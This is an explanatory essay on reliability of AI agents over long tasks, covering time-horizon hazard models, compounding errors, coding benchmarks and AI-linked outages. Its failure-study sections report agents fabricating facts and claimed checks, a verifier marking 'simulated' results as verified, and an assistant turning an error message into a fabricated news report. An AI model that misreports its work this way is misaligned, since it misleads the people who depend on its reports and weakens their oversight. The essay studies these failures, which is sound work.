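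Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, formalizes the footnote as a theorem. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve is always compatible with a hazard that stays constant within every task, and also with one that rises. Most of the ratios that seemed to refute Ord's first model fall in that range.

METR's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate describes these tasks as a group, but not GPT-5's chance of success on most of them individually.

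Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard, the agent's rate of failure per hour, rises with task length. If the hazard is constant and longer tasks are no harder per hour, the agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task, because both expose it to the same hazard for two hours. If it succeeds in both one-hour runs more often than in the two-hour run, the hazard rises with length.

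Zhao applied this test to the strongest models in METR's data, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. None of the main analyses pointed to a falling hazard. The test indicated a rising hazard for all five of these models in the older data and for nine out of ten in the newer data. But the older-data count dropped to three out of five when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, and the newer-data count dropped to none out of ten on tasks that people had actually been timed on. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore weak, but still stronger than the evidence for a falling one.

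Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models between 2 and 30 human-minutes, then get steadily harder. So a hazard that was constant per unit of difficulty would not be constant per minute. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

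### When one mistake leads to more

The constant-hazard model covers only whether the agent fails. A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, and an older result shows how much damage this can do.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn a task by copying an expert. The training examples contain only situations the expert gets into. If a program learns to drive from a careful driver, its examples all show the road from the middle of the lane, so it has none to follow once it drifts towards the kerb.

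Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. In the worst case, a mistake at step t puts it off course for good, so that every remaining step is wrong as well. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

Ross and Bagnell state the bound as εT², where ε is the error rate on the expert's own situations and T is the number of steps. Because T is squared, doubling the length of a task nearly quadruples the worst-case number of wrong steps. With ε at 0.1%, that number is about 5 in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A test on the expert's own situations would show 99.9% accuracy in both cases.

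The result is an upper limit that depends on how hard it is to get back on course. If the program always recovers within u steps, the expected number of wrong steps is only about uεT. If it recovers within five steps, the two tasks would have about 0.5 and 1 wrong steps, respectively. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the program in the situations its own behaviour leads to, so that it learns what to do there.

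*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested whether a language model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. The models had to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total over many turns, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but accuracy fell as the task went on.

The growing length of the conversation alone could have caused that decline. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the conversation so far to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may well continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models were no less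 susceptible, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the effect.

A longer task can lower a model's accuracy even before the first error. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the result of the previous one. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Over 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task and in 72% when more steps followed. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often in a 96-step task than in a 48-step one.

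Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. This is a problem for the repeated-run test, which depends on the start of a long task being no harder than a short task, and for anyone who checks a step alone and expects it to be as reliable within a longer task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. To do this in practice, someone would have to know that the intermediate value was correct.

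These experiments tested small models on sums, without tools or files. They show that a step can get harder when it is part of a longer task, but they don't measure how often this happens in real work.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues traced the failures in 95 runs by teams of agents, most of which were answering research questions, to the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. In the 88 runs with step numbers, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. Wrong decisions that the agents had enough information to avoid made up 42% of the faults. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact or reported a check without any basis.

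In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 60 of those (88%), the agents failed to act on this evidence. Usually they never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, a verifier described distances as "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and the agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble. Returning to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in a plan or instruction that the agents would have followed again.

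Here, one early error passes from step to step without growing or shrinking, which differs from a slow build-up of small errors. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and reused it.

Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one from beginning to end. The researchers had no human annotations of the same questions for comparison, but they did have human labels for the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. The step Claude marked as the origin of the failure was within one step of that mistake in 59% of runs. It was earlier in 37 runs, which is reasonable, since an early false assumption may lead to a decisive mistake later. It was later in 11, and the researchers examined each of these by hand. A text search, not Claude, produced the separate finding that a content filter had ended many of the runs.

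A more serious limit is that the study covers only failed runs. Suppose agents make one mistake in each of 1,000 runs, repair 900 of them, and fail in the other 100 runs. Someone who studies only those failures will find no repaired mistakes, even though the agents repaired 90% of them. Wang and colleagues' definition has the same effect, because it counts only faults whose consequences reach the final failure, and nobody fully repaired those. Choosing the earliest such fault also moves the median towards the start of the run. The 88% therefore describes only failed runs and isn't the chance that an agent will ignore contrary evidence. Even in this sample, most of the 11 runs with a later origin contained a human-labelled mistake that the agents later fixed.

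Researchers also commonly study failed runs by classifying their symptoms. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. It draws on more than 1,600 records from seven agent systems. Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

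Wang and colleagues applied MAST's labels to their runs and found that one symptom could have many causes. They labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handover between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a faulty brief. A checker that looked for the source of each claimed fact might have caught the fabrications, but it would not have helped a team that answered the wrong question without fabricating anything.

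### Errors retold as news

In most of those runs, the failure was at least visible at the end, as a wrong answer or no answer. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, collected notes and sent its owner summaries through chat apps. Despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, the assistant had 22 silent incidents over eight weeks, in which it was failing while every automatic indicator showed that it was healthy. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

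One began with a malformed character in text that the assistant had collected from the web:

1. The character cut a request short, and the server answered with an error message.
2. A logging function wrote the message to the same output channel as the results, so the program saved it among the day's findings.
3. A language model, asked to find themes in the findings, wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.
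4. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

There was no crisis. Each program had done its own job, and the final text was fluent and on topic. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". An ordinary program that received the error message might have crashed or printed it, and either would have alerted the owner. The language model instead removed the signs of the error while passing on its effect. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

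Four of the 22 incidents involved fabrication of this kind. In another of the four, the assistant received a list of the day's research papers as background and announced that its owner's project had released a new version. The version number existed only in the project's internal change log. The other incidents had more familiar causes, such as a job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. The program that ran the checks also looked for their code in the wrong field, so 67 checks passed for months without running any code.

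A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, often from a vague impression that a digest was thin. Wu also examined the first 15 incidents and found that the automatic checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, there was no check of the relevant kind. The checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the same problem in 13 of the 15.

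These figures come from one system with one owner, who may have been unusually attentive. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, operated the system, wrote up the incidents and classified them, with no independent annotator. Unit tests discovered almost none of the incidents, partly because a failure that a test caught in time never became a silent incident and so wasn't counted. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are also missing. The study shows that thousands of passing tests can coexist with weeks of failure, and how this happens, but it cannot show how common it is.

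### What recovery changes

The case for compounding assumes that mistakes persist. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do harm. The chance of completing n steps is then

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e at 1%, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
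| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. The longest task the agent can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Success still declines with length, but an agent that makes frequent mistakes and repairs them can complete longer tasks than a more careful agent that can't repair its mistakes.

The formula leaves out the harm that repairs can do. If the same agent also "corrects" steps that were right, and breaks 0.5% of them, its success over 100 steps falls from 90% to 55%. The formula also assumes that c is the same for every mistake. An agent can see that a program won't run, but it may get no error message when it has misunderstood what the user wanted. If the agent can never notice 1 in 20 of its mistakes, c cannot rise above 95%, however many times it checks.

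There is direct evidence that agents have become better at correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating a failed action. Both models still struggled when they got no clear feedback.

People seem to be better at long tasks than the agents of early 2025 were. The skilled professionals METR hired succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours), but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. Differences in ability among the professionals could also produce this slower decline.

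The growth in horizons is the strongest evidence against a fixed limit on the length of tasks. In early 2025, the best model in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. By March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR updated its tests on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

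If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the hazard is constant, the chance of failure per human-hour has fallen from about 50% to 1.7% in under two years. The horizons do not show how much of this drop comes from fewer mistakes and how much from better repair. The agent also does not have to do all the repairing itself. With voting among several answers at every step, a small model has already completed more than a million moves of a puzzle without an error.

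METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have a clear test of success, which makes mistakes easier to notice. Work inside a company often has neither feature. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Compounding errors could explain part of the gap between benchmark results and company work, but so could missing background knowledge or stricter judges.

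Success on long tasks also depends on how consistently a model gets easy things right. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try but only 87% correctly ten times in a row. Many of its errors must be intermittent, because the two scores would be equal if it failed the same questions every time.

An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never repairs its errors would complete 100 steps without an error only about 5% of the time. Intermittent errors are easier to repair than consistent ones, but only if something reveals that the first attempt was wrong. If an error depends on how a question is worded, an agent that asks itself the same question again would probably not find it.

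## Does software maintained by AI agents get worse while its tests pass?

When an agent finishes a task, its code stays in the program, and the next task builds on it. A mistake that the tests missed can therefore affect later tasks, even if a different agent does them with no memory of the earlier work.

Suppose an online shop charges for delivery on orders under £30, and an agent writes that rule into the checkout page. When the shop adds a phone app, the agent copies the rule into the app instead of having both programs use one function. After a few more changes, there are five copies. Every test passes because the copies agree. Then the shop raises the limit to £40. If the agent has an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, it has only a 77% chance of finding all five (0.95⁵). A test of the checkout page can pass while the app still uses the old limit.

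Hidden dependencies cause similar trouble. Suppose the shop's sales report reads the fourth column of an orders file, and a feature added later inserts a new column before it. The feature works, but the report now prints the wrong figures. This is a regression, and testing only the new feature won't reveal it.

Each copy and each hidden dependency also makes later changes take more work, because someone has to find and update more places. Programmers call this burden technical debt. A test of one change can't measure it, because the extra work comes with changes that nobody has asked for yet.

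### The same tasks, separately and in sequence

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two ways. They took seven open-source projects in five programming languages and divided part of each project's history into milestones, groups of changes that together achieve one goal. The 98 milestones have 109 dependencies between them, and each affects 27 files on average.

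In the separate version, an agent starts each milestone from the project's real code, with the earlier milestones correctly implemented. In the continuous version, it starts from the real code only once and builds every later milestone on its own work. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on, even if those submissions were wrong. The researchers then test a copy of the code.

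They use two kinds of tests. Some fail before a milestone and should pass after it, which shows that the new feature works. Others pass before it and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the old features still work. Recall measures the new features:

recall = N_fixed / N_required

Here N_required is the number of tests that should start passing, and N_fixed is how many of them do. Precision compares improvements with breakages:

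precision = (N_fixed + 1) / (N_fixed + N_broken + 1)

N_broken is the number of old tests that now fail. The added 1 avoids dividing zero by zero when an agent changes nothing. A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

On average, a milestone has about 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for old ones, so breaking a small share of the old tests cuts precision sharply. If an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 18 old ones (0.3%), its precision is 18/36, or 50%, and its score is 67%. If it instead breaks 162 old tests (2.6%), its precision is 10% and its score is 18%.

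With separate tasks, the best models scored above 80%. In the continuous version, none of the 12 models scored above 38%, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in one of two harnesses. The drop was largest for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. No model passed all the tests, old and new, for more than 13.4% of milestones, and those were mostly early ones with few dependencies. (The conference version of the study has the title *EvoClaw*, and its lay summary wrongly describes the 13% as a share of projects.)

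An agent that made every new test pass would score 38% after breaking about 59 of the 6,218 old tests, less than 1%, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that most of the program is broken. Whether this much breakage is tolerable depends on which features broke.

### Why new features kept arriving

Deng and colleagues plotted running totals of recall and precision over each project. The recall total rose in nearly a straight line for the stronger models, so these models implemented about as large a share of the new features late in a project as early on. The precision total levelled off, which means that breakages far outnumbered improvements in late milestones.

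Claude Opus 4.6 did not fully implement the new features, with an average recall of only about 56%, but its ability to add them held up much better than its ability to preserve existing behaviour. One reason may be that the agent receives a description of the new feature, averaging 1,348 words, but nothing comparable for the thousands of old behaviours it has to preserve. It can also often add a feature by writing new code beside the old, whereas avoiding a regression requires knowing what else uses the code it changes.

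Old breakages also persist. Deng and colleagues followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until it passed again or the project ended. Late in the projects, inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the original causes and traced about 57% of the recorded events to code that attempted the right thing but contained a bug. In 17% of all events, such a bug had prevented a later test from running. Part of the fall in precision therefore comes from single bugs that each blocked many tests.

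In the first half of a project, agents typically took fewer steps per milestone than agents doing the same tasks separately, because they already knew the code. Their effort rose later as they spent more time on accumulated errors. Among models from the same company, those that read and searched the code more tended to score higher. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests scored worst. These are correlations, and a more capable model may simply read and search the code more.

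Some of the gap between the two versions may not be the agents' fault. The tests come from the human programmers' code for each project, and an agent that builds on its own work for 14 milestones moves steadily further from that code. A test may then fail because it depends on a detail of the human design. The models may also have seen these well-known projects in training, which would help most when they start from the human code. No human programmers attempted the milestones under the same conditions, so we don't know how large a drop is normal.

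### Extending a program from scratch

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first of these problems. Its agents write a program from scratch and then extend it, so there is no human version to match. The tests run the finished program through its commands or web interface, so any internal design can pass.

The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches for code structures, automatic repairs, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

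The agents never see the tests, so they can't shape their work to fit them. They see only the requirements and a few examples. The benchmark reports three pass rates:

- The core rate counts checkpoints where the program passes the tests of what the requirements explicitly describe or show.
- The isolated rate also requires it to pass the checkpoint's hidden tests of less obvious cases and its tests of how the program handles errors.
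- The strict rate also requires it to pass every test from earlier checkpoints.

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, listed 34 runs on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026. The runs include much newer models than those in SWE-Milestone, whose models date from early 2026, but they don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model and effort setting | Core (%) | Isolated (%) | Strict (%) | Erosion |
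|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, high | 56.1 | 21.9 | 9.7 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 57.7 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 66.8 | 28.1 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 71.9 | 27.6 | 12.8 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66.3 | 29.1 | 14.8 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4 | 31.6 | 16.3 | 0.56 |

At its highest listed effort, GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests at 136 of the 196 checkpoints. It passed all of a checkpoint's own tests at 62, and all of those plus every test from earlier checkpoints at 32. So at 74 checkpoints the main feature worked, but the program mishandled a less obvious case or an error. A developer who tried only the examples in the requirements would have accepted the program at all 74.

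At another 30 checkpoints, the code passed every new test but failed at least one from an earlier checkpoint. Not all of these failures are regressions, because the strict rate counts an old test as failed whether the agent broke the feature or never got it right. An early mistake can therefore cause every later checkpoint to fail the strict measure.

Newer models pass more of the new tests. But in every row of the table, the strict rate is between 44% and 53% of the isolated rate. So when a program does everything new correctly, there is only about a 50% chance that everything old works too, and this has hardly changed between model generations. The chance is lower for later checkpoints, because these figures include first checkpoints, which have no earlier tests to fail.

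Small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one model is better. With 196 checkpoints, a strict rate of 16% has a standard error of at least 2.6 points, and more if success at one checkpoint makes success at the next more likely. The gap between GPT-5.2-Codex (9.7%) and GPT-6 Astra (16.3%) is about two standard errors of the difference.

As the programs grew, the average cost per checkpoint also rose. Across the paper's 15 models, it was 2.2 times as high at the last checkpoint as at the first, while the core rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. This may be because later requirements were harder, and the study did not give agents a clean, correct program at the same point to test that. SWE-Milestone's main advantage is that it made this comparison.

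### Measuring erosion

The last column of the table measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues define the mass of a function f as

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. Each has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, and erosion is zero. If an agent then adds a 100-line function with a complexity of 20, that function's mass is 20 × √100 = 200, and erosion rises to 200/300, or 0.67.

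In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, for example, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose sevenfold. The function handled seven options, and the agent wrote the same two branches for each instead of one helper function for all seven. Each addition was small and reasonable, and could be made without breaking a test.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts and over the histories of 53% of the 473 human Python projects. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human ones. The human figure was similar for hobby projects and famous libraries. Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. That comparison is weaker because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a human project's step is the gap between two randomly chosen changes in its history.

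It is less clear that erosion causes the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The drop in strict rate could be chance, but the result gives no evidence that cleaner code reduced failures. The problems have only three to eight checkpoints, which may be too few for poor structure to do much harm. Erosion is also only a proxy for how hard code is to change, since an agent could lower it by splitting functions in ways that make the program harder to follow.

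Instructions usually made the code cleaner from the start, but it then deteriorated at much the same rate as it did without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when it was given the list of bad habits.

### Worse changes, more changes or less review

The agents in both benchmarks worked without a human reviewer, which most companies would not allow for important code. If companies that use AI nevertheless have more incidents, there are three possible reasons. Each change may be more likely to contain a defect, there may be more changes, or the checks on each change may be weaker. A simple formula combines them:

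defects that reach users = N × d × m

If a company makes N changes a month, a share d of them are defective, and its checks miss a share m of those, then N × d × m defective changes reach users each month. With 1,000 changes, 5% of them defective, and checks that miss a fifth of those, 10 defective changes reach users each month.

| What changes | N | d | m | Defects that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
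| Nothing | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Twice as many changes | 2,000 | 5% | 20% | 20 |
| Worse changes | 1,000 | 7.5% | 20% | 15 |
| Weaker checks | 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 15 |
| All three | 2,000 | 7.5% | 30% | 45 |

The company can't use a count of incidents to tell these explanations apart. Dividing the count by the number of changes removes the effect of N, but to separate d from m, the company would have to examine a sample of changes more thoroughly than usual, or plant known defects and see how many its checks catch.

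The maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed tests, which suggests that passing changes are often of poor quality. A newer benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, supports this. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the benchmark's tasks by the basic measure, but only 15.9% when the measure also covered design. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer by the basic measure (46.5%) but more by the stricter one (29.1%), so the model that passes more tests does not necessarily write better code. However, an AI judge supplies part of the stricter score, and the scores don't show whether human programmers under similar pressure would do better.

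The number of code changes has grown at some companies. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by reviewing its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to roll back changes. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* 98% more merged pull requests with AI assistants but no change in how well organisations delivered software overall.

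If the number of changes doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers have half as much time for each change. There is less direct evidence that this lets more defects through. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a report by JetBrains, a seller of programming tools, in which teams say that reviews are under pressure. Changes may instead wait longer for the same scrutiny, which would delay the software without making it worse.

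*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a survey of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, which sells debugging tools. The survey found that 81% of them had seen an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and that 35% of AI-written code reached users before the engineers fully understood it. Undo benefits if companies worry about bugs, and it surveyed only large firms with complex, critical software. Such firms would have some incidents without AI, so the 81% would be more informative if compared with the number of incidents linked to human-written code, or the number before the firms adopted AI.

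The best-known independent source is DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) measures what it calls instability by two ratios. The change fail rate is the share of deployments (releases to users) that need immediate repair, and the rework rate is the share that were unplanned and made because of an incident. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability". People who used AI more also reported that they and their organisations performed better.

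Both measures are ratios, so more deployments alone should not raise them. DORA's result therefore suggests worse changes or weaker checks, but teams may also be putting more changes into each deployment. If each change has an independent 1% chance of causing an incident, a deployment of 10 changes has a 9.6% chance and one of 20 has an 18.2% chance, even though the changes are no worse. DORA's figures are also people's own estimates from 2025, and they show only a correlation. DORA compares people with similar traits and working conditions, but teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in ways the survey does not record.

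The effect may depend on the code that agents start from. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic says that an agent adding a feature reads the existing code and writes more of the same. If the project's tests already pass and fail at random, the agent will write more tests like them. Both good and bad habits would then build up in the code.

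### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. One stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times obtained two versions of a document for a company meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that went back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting.

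Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

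These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's correction concerns the incidents of one week, while the deleted line concerned a pattern over several months. An "AI-assisted change" can also mean one that a person wrote after asking an AI tool for advice, so both descriptions could fit the wiki incident. Calling that incident unrelated to AI is harder to defend, because the tool presented outdated information as current, though the engineer and the missing safeguards were also causes.

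According to NDTV, citing Business Insider, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews of each change. This requirement applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not the engineers used AI, so the denial and the report about approval rules may both be correct. Roytburg adds that Amazon executive Dave Treadwell wrote that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

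Treadwell's account of the wider pattern points to weak checks. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the Business Insider report, says that in some failures the requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed, and that some changes spread widely because the systems distributing them lacked suitable safeguards. With either problem, a human's mistake could cause an outage as easily as an AI's.

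There is good evidence that bad advice from an AI tool contributed to one outage, but no evidence that AI-written code caused any of the four. The main evidence for the claim about a longer pattern is the deleted line. Testing that claim would require comparing the share of all Amazon's changes that involved AI with the share among changes that caused incidents. If AI assisted half of all changes, it would have assisted about half of the harmful ones even if it didn't make changes any riskier. Large outages also happen without AI, as Microsoft's did that November.

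People sometimes confuse these outages with an earlier one, in December 2025, at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times linked that outage to Kiro, an AI coding tool. GeekWire reports that Amazon then acknowledged a limited disruption but attributed it to a mistake in setting access permissions. Amazon began requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

### Evidence that the decline is avoidable

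To look for signs that AI tools were quickly making public code worse, Orlanski and colleagues compared changes in 321 of the human projects before and after January 2024. Median erosion rose by only 0.014, about half the rise in an agent's program over one checkpoint, and 59% of the projects became more eroded. The rise may have nothing to do with AI, because programs often become more complicated with age. But these established projects have maintainers who can refuse bad changes, and the study does not record how much of their new code AI wrote.

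Some companies report large increases in output without a loss of quality. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says in *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* that it raised its engineering team's throughput to 2.5 times the earlier level without lowering its standards. It attributes this largely to the healthy practices it already had, which agrees with Farcic's point. This is one company's account of its own success, and it has a product to sell to others attempting the same thing.

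Some changes don't need a human reviewer. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most without human involvement. The system that makes these changes predates AI agents. Many of them are similar updates across many programs, such as replacing an old version of a shared component, so engineers can design checks for one kind of change and use them thousands of times. New features vary more, so their side effects are harder to anticipate.

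Newer models have also done well on single large engineering tasks. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100, compared with 96 for a human senior engineer's work and between 33.5 and 63 for three other AI entries. Fable earned 24 of the 25 points for showing that existing features still worked and preserving protections against past incidents, the kind of work at which the agents in SWE-Milestone were weakest. Fable ran at its maximum effort setting and the other AI entries at a lower one, so it may have outscored them partly because it used more computing.

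A good result on one task suggests that an agent can protect old behaviour when explicitly told to, but it doesn't show that the agent would still do so after a hundred changes. Longer tasks alone won't show this either. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks on which agents can work for up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language. An agent could complete such a task perfectly and still leave code that the next agent can't safely change.

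## Which safeguards catch what local checks miss?

Each way that a system can fail despite passing its local checks calls for a different safeguard:

| How the system fails | Safeguards that address it |
|---|---|
| Doubt adds up across parts | A check of the finished result; formal proof |
| Errors grow over time | Regular comparison with an independent measurement |
| Sound parts interact badly | System-wide invariants, fault injection, hazard analysis, staged release |
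| Several checks miss the same error | Planted defects, which reveal what the checks miss |
| People or machines work to pass the check | Checks that the author of the work cannot see or change |

### Checking at the ends

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, which reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. Any of these steps can damage the file. A disk may return wrong data, a program may copy the wrong bytes, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash halfway.

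For the programmers, adding a final check is simpler than making every step more reliable. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that almost always changes if they do. After the transfer, computer B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the numbers differ, A restarts the transfer. This one comparison covers every step, including those nobody thought dangerous. A perfect network would remove only one of the threats, so the program would still need the final check.

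A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lacked such a check. It verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that passed data from one local network to the next. Programmers knew about these checksums and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. People repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through it and had to repair the damaged ones by hand from old listings. At that rate, a 50,000-byte file has about a 5% chance of damage in one transfer and a 63% chance over 20, even though every hop's check passes each time.

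Local checks still save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 1,000 packets arrives complete only once in about 23,000 attempts. If the network resends lost packets itself and so loses only one in 100,000, the file arrives complete 99% of the time. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the lower levels only need to be reliable enough to keep retries rare.

The same argument applies to actions. A network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender wants to know whether the recipient acted on it. A network can also discard duplicate packets, but if a customer sees no response and orders again, the network treats the two orders as different messages. Only the program that handles the orders can make sure that the shop doesn't bill the customer twice.

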